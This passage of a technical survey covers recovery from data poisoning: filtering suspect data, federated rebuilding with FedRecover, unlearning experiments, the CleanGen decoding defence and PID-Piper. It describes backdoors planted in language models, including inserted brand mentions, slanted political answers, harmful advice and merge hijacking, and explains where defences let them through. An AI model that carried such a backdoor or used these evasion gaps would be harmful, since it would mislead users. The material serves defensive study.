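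Filters don't remove images at random. Poisoned images are often easy for a model to learn, but *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2026) finds that some clean images are just as easy, so no fixed threshold separates the two exactly. A filter that discards easily learned images will lose some of the most typical clean ones. Meta-Sift has the opposite bias because it tends to select images that are still recognisable after cropping and blurring. In Dell's mask example, it might choose clear daytime pictures and leave out dark or partly hidden faces. Taking equal numbers from each class wouldn't prevent this, since both masked and unmasked faces can appear in poor light.

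Other filters discard more data. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, two established detectors, Spectral and SPECTRE, removed about 37% of the clean images and reduced accuracy by six to nine points, but still left between a third and four-fifths of the poison in place.

IBM's filter can drop an unpoisoned group of data because the trusted set contains few examples of that group. Suppose a fraud service has a trusted set of 980 domestic payments and 20 foreign ones. A model trained on all the data classifies 940 of the domestic and 18 of the foreign payments correctly, or 95.8% overall. A model trained without the data from foreign merchants gets 950 and 11 right, or 96.1%. The uncalibrated filter would therefore drop the foreign data as harmful, even though doing so lowers accuracy on foreign payments from 90% to 55%. To avoid this, the operator can measure each group's accuracy separately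 and put enough examples of small groups in the trusted set.

Balanced examples also helped SAGE. It mistakenly removed about 180 to 220 clean images when it had confirmed clean images from every class, and about 1,500 to 2,200 when Han and colleagues chose the confirmed images at random, so that some classes might have none.

Dropping a source can even give the attacker what it wanted. If the polluting factory is the only one that emits a certain chemical, removing its readings leaves the model with no examples of that chemical, so the model can't learn that the chemical is harmful. Baracaldo and colleagues point out that an attacker can also place misleading points in the evaluation data so that an honest source looks harmful and the filter removes it. In both cases, the regulator needs replacement data on the missing conditions, for instance from sensors it supervises.

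An operator can limit the damage by listing which sources, classes and conditions the selection removed. When the clean model recomputes old predictions, the operator should send stored inputs from those groups to a person, because the model was trained on few or no similar cases.

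## Rebuilding or repairing the model: FedRecover and the unlearning experiments

An operator who has decided which data to trust can retrain the model on the secure data alone, approximate that retraining from records kept during the original training, or try to remove the poison's influence from the existing model. Researchers call the third approach unlearning.

Researchers usually judge the other two methods against retraining, because a model retrained without the poisoned data can't learn from it. Retraining is also the slowest method, although restarting from a snapshot, as in Dell's design, saves much of the work. An unlearned model was trained on the poison, so it isn't strictly clean. Only tests can show whether it behaves like a clean model, and the results of the experiments below differ greatly depending on the test.

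### When the operator doesn't hold the data

Retraining is especially awkward in federated learning, where many participants, called clients, train one model together without handing over their data. Google uses it for next-word prediction in its Gboard keyboard, for example. In each round, a server sends the current model to the clients. Each client works out from its own data how the model should change and returns this update, and the server combines the updates into the next version:

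*w*ₜ₊₁ = *w*ₜ − η *A*(*g*ₜ¹, …, *g*ₜⁿ)

Here *w*ₜ is the model in round *t*, *g*ₜⁱ is the update from client *i*, η is the step size, and *A* is the rule for combining updates, such as an average.

A malicious client can poison its own training data or send a made-up update. Only the first is data poisoning in the strict sense, but either can corrupt the shared model. The server may need many rounds of updates to detect the malicious clients, and by then the model is usually corrupted. The server can exclude them, but it can't retrain the model without the remaining clients, whose phones hold the training data. It may not be able to return to an earlier version either, because the round in which the attack began is unknown.

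*FedRecover* (Cao, Jia and colleagues, 2022) proposes a way to rebuild the model with little help from the clients. During the original training, the server stores the shared model and every client's update in each round. Once it has identified the malicious clients, it starts again from the original untrained model and repeats every round without them. In most rounds, it estimates the update each remaining client would have sent.

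The server can't just replay the stored updates, because each client calculated them for a model that the attackers had distorted. In an invented example, a model has a single weight *w*, and an honest client's data fit best at *w* = 3. The client's update at any weight is 2(*w* − 3). By round 50 of the original training, the attackers had moved the weight to 1, so the client sent −4. In round 50 of the recovery, the weight is 2, so the client's correct update would be −2.

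To correct the stored value, the server needs the rate at which this client's update changes with the weight. It can calculate this from an earlier recovery round in which the client sent an exact update. Suppose that in that round the weight was 1.5 and the update was −3, while in the original training the weight was 0.5 and the update was −5. The update changed by 2 when the weight changed by 1, so the rate is 2, and the estimate for round 50 is −4 + 2 × (2 − 1) = −2.

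The general formula is

estimated update = *ḡ* + *H*(*ŵ* − *w̄*)

where *ḡ* is the stored update, *w̄* the stored model, *ŵ* the recovered model in the same round, and *H* the table of rates of change, known as the Hessian matrix. For a model with a million weights, *H* would have a trillion entries. The server therefore never computes it in full, and uses a standard method called L-BFGS to approximate the product *H*(*ŵ* − *w̄*) from the last few exact updates. In the example the estimate is exactly right because the rate is constant. In a neural network the rate keeps changing, so errors build up unless the server asks for exact updates now and then.

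### What FedRecover saves and what it needs

In Cao and colleagues' default settings, the server asks all clients for exact updates in the first 20 rounds, every tenth round after that, and the last 5 rounds. It also asks an individual client for an exact update whenever an estimate contains an unusually large value. Over 2,000 rounds, the fixed schedule requires 20 + 197 + 5 = 222 exact rounds, so each client avoids about 89% of the work of retraining. In one of their tests, clients avoided 88.5% to 88.9% of that work.

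The experiments used handwritten digits, pictures of clothing, shopping records and movement data from smartphones, and usually a fifth of the clients were malicious. In one test on the digits, 40 of the 100 clients planted a backdoor that worked every time. Full retraining and FedRecover both reduced the backdoor's success rate to 1%, and both resulting models misread 7% of ordinary digits. FedRecover required 88% less work from the clients than full retraining.

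The next table shows the results of leaving out parts of the method. The researchers tested each version against the Trim attack, in which malicious clients send made-up updates designed to push the shared model as far off course as possible.

| Version | Errors on digits | Errors on shopping records |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Complete FedRecover | 7% | 13% |
| Without exact updates at the end | 9% | 18% |
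| Without exact updates for unusual values | 26% | 14% |
| Without exact updates every tenth round | 37% | 35% |
| Exact rounds only, without estimates | 61% | Not reported |

Exact rounds alone were far from enough, so much of the recovery depends on the estimates. Replaying the stored updates without correcting them gave even worse results, close to random guessing.

For simple models, Cao and colleagues also prove a limit on how far the recovered model can differ from a retrained one. If every malicious client has been caught and the server takes plain averages, the distance between the two models after many rounds is at most

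η*M* / (1 − √(1 − ημ))

where *M* is the largest error in any estimated update and μ is the minimum curvature of the clients' loss functions. For small steps this is about 2*M*/μ, so halving the estimation error halves the possible gap. The proof doesn't apply to neural networks, including those in the experiments.

The server will often miss some malicious clients, and these can attack again whenever it asks for exact updates. FedRecover still performed about as well as retraining, except with plain averaging when at least 40% of the attackers had escaped detection. But retraining also included the missed attackers, so matching its performance doesn't prove that FedRecover removed their influence. FedRecover also stayed close to retraining when the server wrongly excluded up to half of the honest clients.

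Storage is a larger obstacle. The experiments needed at most 200 gigabytes, but Cao and colleagues estimate that a service with a million clients, each taking part in 100 rounds, would need about 100 terabytes even for a small image model. As with Dell's stored inputs, the operator has to keep all this before knowing of any attack. The stored updates are also a privacy risk if someone breaks into the server after training.

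The 88% saving is in the clients' work, not in the time until a usable model is ready. The server must still go through all 2,000 rounds and, in most of them, estimate an update for nearly every client. Elapsed time matters more to an operator with a backlog of poisoned predictions, but the experiments don't measure it.

### Hiding the updates from one another

*PDLRecover* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) adapts the method to networks without a central server, in which clients exchange updates directly. Updates can reveal something about the data used to compute them, so a client wouldn't want its neighbours to keep copies. PDLRecover splits each update into shares using Shamir's secret sharing, and the clients store only shares.

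For example, two clients might have secret updates of 5 and 3. The first picks a random line that crosses the vertical axis at 5, say 5 + 2*x*, and the second picks 3 + 4*x*. One participant's shares are the values of the two lines at *x* = 1, which are 7 and 7, and another's are the values at *x* = 2, which are 9 and 11. Each participant adds its two shares, giving 14 and 20. The line through these sums is 8 + 6*x*, which crosses the axis at 8, so the participants learn the total of the two updates without learning either one. The actual system uses curves of higher degree, so more participants must combine their shares. It also uses whole numbers within a fixed range, so that a single share reveals nothing.

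This works for model recovery because each client needs only the combined update to take the next step. The protection fails if enough clients collude. It may also be missing in the final 25 rounds, since the description of those rounds leaves out secret sharing, although the published algorithm includes it.

Li and colleagues tested the method with 200 clients, up to 60 of them malicious. The attack planted a backdoor through altered training data, which is data poisoning in the strict sense. The table shows their comparison of accuracy after recovery.

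| Data | Full retraining | FedRecover | PDLRecover |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Handwritten digits | 95.4% | 94.7% | 93.9% |
| Clothing | 94.9% | 85.8% | 93.2% |
| Movement | 94.6% | 87.2% | 93.4% |

The paper elsewhere gives PDLRecover's accuracy as about 91% to 92%, so differences of a point or two in the table don't mean much. The results cover only overall accuracy, not how often the backdoor's trigger still works after recovery.

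PDLRecover took about a third less time than retraining, although its schedule calls for exact updates in only about 81 of 1,000 rounds. Estimating and combining the shares evidently takes up much of the time saved by skipping exact updates in the other rounds. FedRecover divides the work differently, but its saving in elapsed time may also be much smaller than 88%. Li and colleagues mention a later method by Jiang and others that speeds up FedRecover by storing less and rolling back to an earlier model where possible.

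### Finding only part of the poison

FedRecover excludes whole clients, but in an ordinary dataset the operator has to find the individual poisoned records and will probably miss some. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (Goel, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024) tested how much the missed records matter.

The researchers planted a BadNets backdoor by adding a white patch and the same false label to 500 of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10. They then applied five remedies, assuming that the operator had found a random portion of the poisoned images, from 10% to all of them.

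| Remedy | How it works | Time | Change in ordinary accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Retraining | Starts again without the identified images | 49.9 minutes | +0.75 points |
| Fine-tuning | Continues training without the identified images | 10.5 minutes | +0.97 points |
| Scrub | Moves the model away from its answers on the identified images, then refreshes the rest | 16.9 minutes | +0.69 points |
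| Bad Teacher | Makes the answers on the identified images random | 33.2 minutes | +0.29 points |
| Selective Synaptic Dampening (SSD) | Shrinks the weights that matter most for the identified images | 1.8 minutes | −8.94 points |

Retraining removed the backdoor when the operator had found all the poisoned data, but brought no improvement when the operator had found less than 80% of it. About a hundred poisoned images among 50,000 were enough to give the new model the same backdoor. This supports the concern about Dell's partial reversion, which would leave a fifth of the poisoned data in place to save half the time.

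Few inspections find 80% of the poison. In the Meta-Sift experiment, professional annotators missed over 86% of the poisoned images that had correct labels. An operator who relied on such an inspection could still have a poisoned model after retraining, however long the retraining took. An early enough cutoff date avoids this problem.

SSD was the only remedy that worked when little of the poison had been identified. It measures how strongly each weight affects the model's error on the identified poison and on the rest of the data, then shrinks the weights whose effect on the poison is unusually large relative to their effect on the rest. With 50 of the 500 poisoned images identified, it largely removed the backdoor in under two minutes.

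The repair lowered ordinary accuracy by almost nine points, from 90.52% to about 81.6%. If an operator used the repaired model to recompute 10,000 ordinary predictions, the number of errors would rise from about 950 to about 1,840. The identified images all carry the same false label, so the backdoor can only have caused predictions of that class, and the operator can avoid many of the added errors by recomputing only those predictions. With ten equally common classes, about 9,000 of the 10,000 ordinary predictions could stay as they are, and the operator could have a person check the rest wherever the two models disagree.

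In a second test, the researchers swapped the labels of half the cats and half the dogs, which could happen through an attack or careless labelling. Retraining improved the model steadily as the operator found more of the wrong labels, but SSD didn't improve it at all. Goel and colleagues found a likely reason in the weights. The backdoor depended heavily on a few of them, with importance ratios as high as 800, while the confusion between cats and dogs was spread over many, with no ratio above 200. Shrinking a few weights can therefore remove the link between a white patch and a label, but can't teach the model to tell cats from dogs.

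An operator often won't know which kind of poisoning has occurred, and no remedy dealt with both kinds when a fifth or more of the poison was still unidentified. SSD's settings also need careful tuning, and the researchers reported its best result for each amount of identified poison. They assumed that the identified images were a random sample, but a real inspection would tend to find the most obvious ones. They left to later work the problems of attackers who know which remedy the operator will use and of clean images wrongly identified as poison.

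The number of possible labels also affects how well Scrub works. On a medical dataset of lymph-node scans labeled either cancer or no cancer, it worked well even when little of the poison had been identified, because pushing a model away from the wrong label leaves only the right one.

### Unlearning in text summaries

Thota and Nilizadeh (2026) report in *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* that moving a poisoned model away from bad summaries works. A summary can be wrong in countless ways, so moving away from a bad one doesn't specify a good one. The approach presumably works because the model could already summarise before the poisoning. Their experiments involve data poisoning in the strict sense, where an attacker adds doctored document-summary pairs to the small dataset on which an operator fine-tunes a language model. The false summaries reverse the tone of the document, add abusive language,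 change a fact, or introduce a bias against a social group. The attack uses no trigger, so the model can misbehave on any document.

The defence first estimates how much the model's error on 1,000 clean documents would change if each training pair were given more weight in training. It then selects the most influential 20% of pairs, which in the tests contained 87% to 89% of the poisoned ones. Other programs check the selected pairs for the four kinds of tampering. One, for example, compares the tone of the summary with that of the document, and another checks whether the document supports the facts stated in the summary.

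The last step is gradient ascent. The operator reverses normal training for the flagged pairs, adjusting the weights in small steps to increase the model's error on them and undo what it learned from them. This runs for at most 50 steps. Every ten steps, the operator checks the quality of summaries on clean documents and returns to the previous checkpoint if it has dropped below 95% of its earlier level. For about 1,000 flagged pairs, this takes 30 to 40 minutes on one graphics card, and Thota and Nilizadeh put the total resources needed at a quarter to a sixth of those for full retraining.

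The reported average recovery was 85.3% across nine models and six datasets, with 2.5% to 50% of the training data poisoned. Recovery was 78% to 82% against attackers who adapted to the defence, for instance by making each poisoned pair less influential.

The recovery rate is the share of poisoned training samples that count as recovered. A sample counts as recovered if the model no longer shows the relevant fault on similar, unseen documents. At a rate of 85.3%, the fault would remain for about 147 of 1,000 poisoned pairs. The rate doesn't measure how many of the new summaries are correct or match those of a retrained model.

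Another problem is that the evaluation checks the model's summaries for reversed tone, abuse and factual errors with the same kinds of programs that the defence uses to find these faults in the training data. If the tone checker misses irony, the defence will leave ironic poisoned summaries in the training data, and the evaluation may count the model's resulting ironic summaries as recovered. Human readers, or at least different programs, would make the result more convincing.

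Ordinary quality scores can't replace these checks because they mostly measure how many words a summary shares with a reference summary, and Thota and Nilizadeh designed the attacks to leave them almost unchanged. Poisoning also made the models copy more sentences from the document instead of rephrasing them. After unlearning, the models regained 94% to 96% of their original tendency to rephrase. This measure is separate from the 85.3% and describes the summaries' style more than their truth.

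A news service could use such a repaired model to draft replacements for a month of poisoned summaries. At the reported recovery rate, someone would still need to check the new summaries against the articles, at least where the poisoning concerned facts.

### Correct answers, wrong decisions

Another way to repair a language model is to train it further on the truth. Tian and Rizoiu (2026) found in *Misinformation Without Triggers* that after this training a model can pass a direct test and still be almost useless for decisions that depend on the corrected facts.

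The unlearning experiments used models poisoned with statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin". The models then played a game called Guess the Capital. The board shows eight cities. The model, which can't see the board, answers seven questions of the form "Is the capital of France one of these four cities?" A simple program then picks the city that best fits the answers. The questions overlap enough for the program to pick the right city even if one answer is wrong. Since the program never changes, any difference in the results must come from the model's answers. A random choice would be right 12.5% of the time.

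In the main correction experiment, false capitals had replaced the true ones in the training text. The researchers then gave each poisoned model 2,048 more training updates with the true statements, and did the same for matching models that had never been trained on the false ones.

| Measure after correction | Poisoned models | Clean models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prefer the true capital when asked directly | 96.4–100% | Not reported |
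| Pick the right city in the game | 10.8% | 88.4% |

An operator who tested the repaired models only by asking for the capitals would have approved them, but in the game they did slightly worse than chance. On 696 of the 825 boards, the program picked the wrong city even though the model favoured the true capital in all five forms of the direct test.

The models' yes-or-no answers had become almost meaningless, with "true" given to 50.1% of the questions where it was correct and 49.0% of those where it wasn't. A return to the false capitals accounted for only 25 boards, so searching the repaired model's outputs for the attacker's chosen answer would have found little wrong.

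Any further training can damage a model, so Tian and Rizoiu compared the correction with an equal amount of training on text that left out the affected countries. They measured the difference for poisoned models and subtracted the same difference for clean ones. By this measure, the correction damaged the poisoned models by 67.3, 27.3 and 72.4 points more than the clean ones in the three runs. The harm seems to have come from something about correcting a model that had learned the opposite, but the experiment doesn't establish what.

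The result was much better when the researchers had added the false statements beside the true ones instead of replacing them. After correction, both the poisoned and the clean models preferred the true capital 98.8% of the time. The poisoned models' accuracy in the game fell from 88.8% to 82.7%, and they did better than the clean models in some comparisons and worse in others. Tian and Rizoiu say that most of the ability came back, although judging by these figures, most of it seems never to have been lost. It may therefore matter to an operator whether true records about the same subject remained in the training data during the attack.

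The correction results are limited to one model, with three runs in each setting and a different set of 11 capitals in each run of the main experiment. Llama and Gemma models lost much of their ability in the game after correction even when they had never been poisoned, so those tests can't separate the effect of poisoning from that of the extra training. The researchers plan to vary the conditions one at a time to find out when correction restores both the answer and the decision.

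Further training without the poison didn't help either. In the experiment with added falsehoods, 2,048 updates on unrelated text increased the number of prompts that produced a false capital from 121 to 146 out of 165. Operators who keep training a model on clean data after an attack therefore can't assume that the effects of the poison will fade.

A related test used real Facebook posts about the Australian bushfires of 2019–20. The posts claimed more than 180 arrests for arson, when police had charged 24 people over deliberately lit fires. They misled readers and weren't meant to attack a language model, but they had a similar effect when used as training data. As training continued, the number of replies giving the exact figure of 183 fell from 22 to 3 out of 48. But the models gave other inflated figures instead, and their errors on decisions that depended on whether the number was above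 50 or 100 rose from 78 to 86 out of 96. An operator who checked only for the number 183 would have thought the model was recovering.

### Repair or rebuild

Whether repair is worth the risk depends first on how much time it saves. In the mask-recognition example, six days of poisoned predictions take 48 hours to recompute. Rebuilding from a snapshot takes six hours, during which the backlog grows, so the last replacement prediction is ready after about 56 hours. A two-minute repair would save only eight hours. Without a clean snapshot, the operator would have to retrain from scratch. If that took more than four days with the poisoned model still running, the last replacement would be ready after nearly eight days, and a quick repair would save almost six days.

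A repaired model is good enough to make replacement predictions when the operator can check it on the same task, using inputs of the kind the attacker targeted and known correct answers. A fraud service can often do this because some of the payments in its records have since been disputed or confirmed. It can run those payments through the repaired model and count the frauds caught and the legitimate payments blocked. If both figures are close to those of the last clean snapshot on the same payments, there is little reason to wait for a rebuilt model. If the snapshot does better, the operator should use it instead.

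The check is harder for a language model that people use for many purposes. In the capitals experiment, results on a test of plain facts were almost no help in predicting decisions based on those facts, and no operator can test every use. The sensible course is to rebuild the model from a version that predates the poison. If that would take months, the operator could limit the repaired model to tasks on which it has passed tests and tell users which of its earlier answers remain in doubt.

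Rebuilding is also better when the operator has found only part of the poison, provided an early cutoff date or a reliable record of sources keeps the rest out of the new training data.

A model that isn't good enough to replace predictions can still help decide which ones to review first. Suppose the fraud service has 28 million suspect scores, and its repaired model gives a different result from the poisoned one on 2% of them. The service could review those 560,000 first, starting with the largest payments, while the rebuilt model trains. It would not send out corrections based only on the repaired model. The rebuilt model would later score all 28 million, including any frauds that both earlier models had missed.

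## Replacing suspect outputs as they are produced: CleanGen

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. An operator who thinks the model may have a backdoor can therefore have a second model check each token and replace suspect ones before the user sees them. *CleanGen* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes such a method. The attacks it tests are data poisoning in the strict sense, because the attacker plants a trigger and a chosen response in some of the fine-tuning examples.

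Dell's designs correct predictions after users have received them, while CleanGen replaces suspect outputs before delivery. With CleanGen, an output would need to be recalled only if the check missed it.

### Checking one token

At each step, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. When a prompt contains the trigger, a backdoored model gives the attacker's tokens much higher probabilities than a model that never trained on the poisoned examples. CleanGen runs such a model, called the reference model, beside the suspect one and computes a suspicion score for each token the suspect model picks:

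*s* = *P*(token) / *P*ref(token)

*P* is the probability from the suspect model and *P*ref is the probability from the reference model, both based on the same question and answer so far. If the score is 20 or more, CleanGen replaces the token with the one the reference model predicts. The suspect model then continues from the corrected text.

In one of the attacks, the poisoned model inserts the name McDonald's into its answers. Suppose it has written "Polygons appear in everyday objects, such as" and gives "McDonald" a probability of 0.80, while the reference model gives it 0.004. The score is 200, so CleanGen replaces the token with the reference model's most probable token, "floor". The poisoned model then continues with "tiles", which it gives a probability of 0.90 and the reference model gives 0.60. The score is only 1.5, so CleanGen keeps "tiles".

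Because a probability can't exceed 1, the score can reach 20 only if the reference model gives the token a probability of 5% or less. Two unpoisoned models often assign different probabilities to the same token, and a threshold this high keeps CleanGen from replacing most tokens for that reason alone. CleanGen also keeps any attacker's token to which the reference model gives a probability above 5%.

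Visa's model cache compares models too, but it does so on a batch of finished classifications.

### Attack success and answer quality

Li and colleagues tested five attacks on three chat models, Alpaca, Alpaca 2 and Vicuna, each with about 7 billion weights. Attack success in the table is the share of test prompts that produced the response the attacker wanted. Answer quality is the score on MT-bench, a set of questions whose answers another language model grades out of ten.

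| Attacker's aim | Success without defence | Success with CleanGen | Quality without defence | Quality with CleanGen | Time per token |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Negative answers about Joe Biden | 35% | 2% | 5.08 | 5.11 | 1.50 times |
| An extra line in Python code | 45% | 0% | 5.02 | 5.14 | 1.30 times |
| Mentions of McDonald's | 20% | 0% | 6.10 | 6.09 | 1.21 times |
| Harmful advice in a longer conversation | 65% | 2% | 6.31 | 6.30 | 1.19 times |
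| Harmful advice in a single answer | 77% | 3% | 5.81 | 5.77 | 1.32 times |

Defences that changed the suspect model itself did worse overall. Further training on clean data preserved answer quality, but three of the five attacks still succeeded at least a quarter of the time. Pruning (removing some of the model's weights) followed by more training cut every attack's success rate to 12% or less, but answer quality fell to between 3.76 and 4.70.

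Removing the attacker's content doesn't make an answer correct. When Li and colleagues asked a poisoned model what a polygon is, its answer ended by mentioning the golden arches of the McDonald's logo. CleanGen removed the advertisement, but the new answer wrongly described polygons as having "closed curves".

### Four tokens at a time

Checking each token separately would require running both models for every token, so answers would take about twice as long. CleanGen therefore lets the suspect model write four tokens and then has the reference model check all four in a single run, which is possible because a language model can compute the probabilities of all the tokens in an existing text at once. If the second token is suspicious, CleanGen keeps the first, replaces the second with the reference model's choice, and discards the third and fourth because the suspect model wrote them to follow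 the replaced token.

Let *k* be the number of tokens per check and *q* the chance that CleanGen replaces any given token. Each round takes *k* + 1 runs and yields on average (1 − (1 − *q*)ᵏ) / *q* usable tokens. If both models take equally long per run, the time per token compared with an undefended model is

(*k* + 1)*q* / (1 − (1 − *q*)ᵏ)

Li and colleagues measured *q* at 0.089. The table compares the formula's results for that value with the average times they recorded.

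| Tokens per check | Time per token by the formula | Measured average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2.00 times | 1.85 times |
| 4 | 1.43 times | 1.30 times |
| 10 | 1.61 times | 1.53 times |
| 20 | 2.21 times | 1.93 times |

CleanGen runs the reference model too often if it checks only a few tokens at a time, and it discards too many tokens after each replacement if it checks many. Checking four at a time is the best compromise in both columns.

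The measured times come from 30 harmful prompts for each attack. On ordinary prompts, CleanGen replaced fewer than 5% of tokens, so it discards fewer tokens and should be slightly faster. At a 5% replacement rate, the formula gives 1.35 times for checks of four tokens.

### What if the reference model is poisoned too?

CleanGen fails if both models carry the same backdoor. If the suspect model gives "McDonald" a probability of 0.80 and the reference model gives it 0.70, the score is 1.1 and CleanGen keeps the token. Li and colleagues list this as a limitation. They require only a reference model that the same attacker hasn't compromised, not a perfectly clean one.

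To test the weaker requirement, they used reference models whose backdoors differed from the suspect model's. Across six combinations of three attacks, the suspect model's backdoor worked at most 5% of the time. On a later poster, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) claim that the method also works when related attacks have compromised the two models.

These success rates don't measure the effect of the reference model's own backdoor, which could introduce an attack that the suspect model never had. Suppose a prompt contains the reference model's trigger but not the suspect model's. The suspect model picks an ordinary word with a probability of 0.50, while the reference model, its backdoor now active, gives that word 0.01. The score is 50, so CleanGen would replace the harmless word with one that the reference model's attacker wants.

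The choice of reference model is also limited, because both models must divide text into the same tokens. This often means picking one from the same family, which may have been trained on some of the same poisoned data. A snapshot from before the attack, as in Dell's design, would be a natural candidate because it uses the same tokens and can already perform the task.

Li and colleagues built their reference models by fine-tuning publicly available Llama models on about 2,000 examples. The reference models built from four starting models all kept attack success at 5% or below. Although the paper describes the reference model as less capable than the suspect one, these four had 7 or 13 billion weights, at least as many as the models they were checking. The tests therefore don't show whether a much smaller reference model would be enough.

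### Later tests on other models and attacks

Other researchers have since confirmed much of the result. In *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* (2026), CleanGen reduced the success rates of three attacks on Llama 2 to zero, from between 90% and 99.6%, with almost no change in quality on ordinary prompts. The paper limits this finding to cases where the operator has a trusted reference model suited to the task and can read the token probabilities.

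*Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues, 2026) studied a malicious model builder who can poison any share of the training data, up to all of it. The backdoors slanted answers about abortion, Joe Biden and OpenAI. The paper compared CleanGen with CROW, a defence that retrains the suspect model. With the original clean model as its reference, CleanGen brought the tone of the answers closer to the original than CROW did. It also hardly lowered scores on a general knowledge test, whereas CROW lowered them substantially.

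In *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*, Min, Pham and Sun (2026) tested newer models and found larger differences between them. They combined seven poisoning attacks with two aims: making the model refuse requests or answer negatively. Their own method, LCF, tracks how the suspect model's internal values change from layer to layer and blocks the answer if the pattern is unusual.

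| Model | Attack success without defence | With CleanGen | With LCF | Ordinary prompts that LCF blocked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3-8B | 97.5% | 1.3% | 4.2% | 12.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.6% | 3.7% | 0.9% | 15.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 99.9% | 12.3% | 0.7% | 14.8% |

The Llama averages leave out one combination in which the poisoned model misbehaved even without a trigger. On average, between 1.6% and 3.6% of CleanGen's answers to ordinary prompts were incoherent.

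On Gemma, CleanGen let through 2.7% to 9.5% of the refusals and 6.5% to 32% of the negative answers. Negative answers may get through more often because a negative tone can build up gradually, whereas a refusal depends on a few opening words. If the suspect model gives each of ten slightly unkind words three times the reference model's probability, the whole phrase is about 59,000 times as likely as under the reference model, but each word's ratio is still far below the threshold of 20. Even so, most alternatives did far worse on Gemma. After retraining on clean examples, the attacks still worked 99.8% of the time.

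### Wrong labels are harder to catch

*Merge Hijacking* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports a more serious weakness. In this attack, the attacker publishes a backdoored model, and a user merges its weights with those of other models. The attacker trains on poisoned data but also edits the weights directly, so the attack goes beyond data poisoning. CleanGen reduced the attack's success rate from 100% to zero when the backdoor made the merged model output a fixed word, but only from about 96% to between 70% and 72% when it made the model give the wrong label in a classification task.

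The 5% limit probably explains part of this. Suppose a poisoned model labels a hateful message "harmless" with a probability of 0.99, while a clean model gives "harmless" 0.10 and "hateful" 0.90. The clean model alone would label the message correctly, but the score is only 0.99/0.10 = 9.9, so CleanGen keeps the wrong label. A lower threshold would correct this error but would also overrule the suspect model more often when it is right. An operator whose model gives short verdicts, such as whether a payment is fraudulent, would therefore do better to always use the clean model's answer.

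Yuan and colleagues also tested an unsuitable reference model, one trained to sort news articles by topic. A token can look suspicious simply because the reference model wasn't trained for the task. In the fixed-word test, accuracy on ordinary inputs fell from 84.8% to 56.8% when the task was detecting hate speech, and from 84.6% to 59.4% when it was judging whether a sentence answers a question.

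### Partial replacement or a complete switch

If the reference model is as good as the suspect one, the operator should switch to it, because that removes the backdoor completely and needs only one model. CleanGen is useful when the suspect model is clearly better, such as when the operator spent months fine-tuning it and the only clean alternative is an early version. On ordinary prompts, CleanGen keeps more than 95% of the suspect model's tokens.

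Some of the models that Das and colleagues tested scored higher on the knowledge test with CleanGen than the original clean model did. Das and colleagues suggest that these models had gained useful knowledge during the poisoned fine-tuning. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the fact that the same models scored below the original without CleanGen.

Selective replacement requires the reference model to run on every request, including the great majority that contain no trigger. Das et al. and Min et al. note that the operator has to keep two models in memory, which takes about twice the space. Because answers also take 30% longer, a service that could produce 100 a second would produce about 77. If 70 requests arrive every second, its spare capacity falls from 30 answers a second to about 7, and any backlog takes more than four times as long to clear.

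Defenses that need no reference model avoid this overhead. *ConfGuard* (2025) monitors the suspect model's probabilities, because a backdoored model tends to produce its planted text with unusually high and steady confidence. This adds almost no delay, but the pattern may be weaker when the attacker wants a general tone rather than a fixed text. *Purifying Generative LLMs from Backdoors without Prior Knowledge or Clean Reference* proposes repairing the model. LCF adds less than 0.1% to the running time, but when it blocks a prompt, the user gets a fallback message instead of an answer. An operator could perhaps send only the blocked prompts to a clean model, though Min and colleagues did not test this. With a false alarm rate of about 15%, the clean model would handle roughly one in seven ordinary requests.

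CleanGen also leaves the poisoned model in service, so strictly speaking the exposure window stays open. Users still receive the attacker's content whenever the check misses it, and an operator who relies on the check may feel less urgency to rebuild the model.

Answers generated before the operator turned on CleanGen still need correcting. The operator could score these answers and regenerate only those with suspicious tokens, rather than rerun every stored prompt. Scoring requires only one run of each model over a finished text. But ordinary answers contain suspicious tokens too. If 2% of ordinary tokens exceed the threshold, about 87% of ordinary 100-token answers will contain at least one.

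Counting the suspicious tokens in each answer wouldn't reliably solve this. In the attack that adds a line to Python code, Li and colleagues found that CleanGen replaced a smaller share of tokens with the trigger present than without it, because the planted line was such a small part of the program. The operator would have to regenerate nearly everything or know enough about the attack to search for the planted text.

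## A clean model on standby in robotic vehicles: PID-Piper

PID-Piper protects drones and rovers against false sensor readings during operation, not against poisoned training data. For example, an attacker can broadcast false GPS signals or aim loud noise at a drone's gyroscope, the sensor that measures how it is turning. The vehicle's software is intact but works from wrong measurements. PID-Piper is still relevant to poisoned models because its designers measured how well a model trained only on attack-free data can take over in the middle of an operation, a measurement missing from Dell's patents.

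### Why the ordinary controller overreacts

Most drones and rovers steer with a PID (proportional-integral-derivative) controller. It compares a target, such as a position, with the measured value and calculates a correction from the current error, the accumulated past error and how fast the error is changing. This works well when wind blows a drone off course. But when a GPS reading is false, the controller corrects an error that doesn't exist, and so steers the drone away from its intended path.

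In *PID-Piper*, Dash, Li and colleagues (2021) attacked a drone's GPS on a straight stretch of flight, where its sideways tilt should have stayed near zero. The position error was at most 0.2 metres, but the controller's tilt commands swung between −10 and 20 degrees. The controller calculates speed from position, acceleration from speed and tilt from acceleration, so a small position error can grow at each step.

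The researchers therefore trained a neural network to predict the PID controller's output from the vehicle's target and current measurements. For each vehicle, they recorded 30 attack-free missions, using 24 for training and 6 for testing. They assume the attacker can't poison these recordings, so the network is a clean model. The PID controller is a fixed set of formulas, so there is no poisoned model to replace.

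A network that imitates an overreacting controller might overreact too. To prevent this, Dash and colleagues removed the inputs that fluctuate most under attack, such as speed, acceleration and raw GPS values, which reduced the number of inputs from 44 to 24. They also chose a type of network that retains information about recent inputs and gives less weight to any that change suddenly.

Under attack, the PID controller's tilt commands were wrong by 8.09 degrees on average. The network's were wrong by 5.85 degrees with all its inputs and by 0.86 degrees with the reduced set, so most of the improvement came from reducing the inputs. In an alternative design, the network estimated the vehicle's position and the PID controller computed the commands. Even with the reduced inputs, the error was 3.91 degrees, because the PID controller overcorrected for the remaining position error.

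### From the alarm back to normal control

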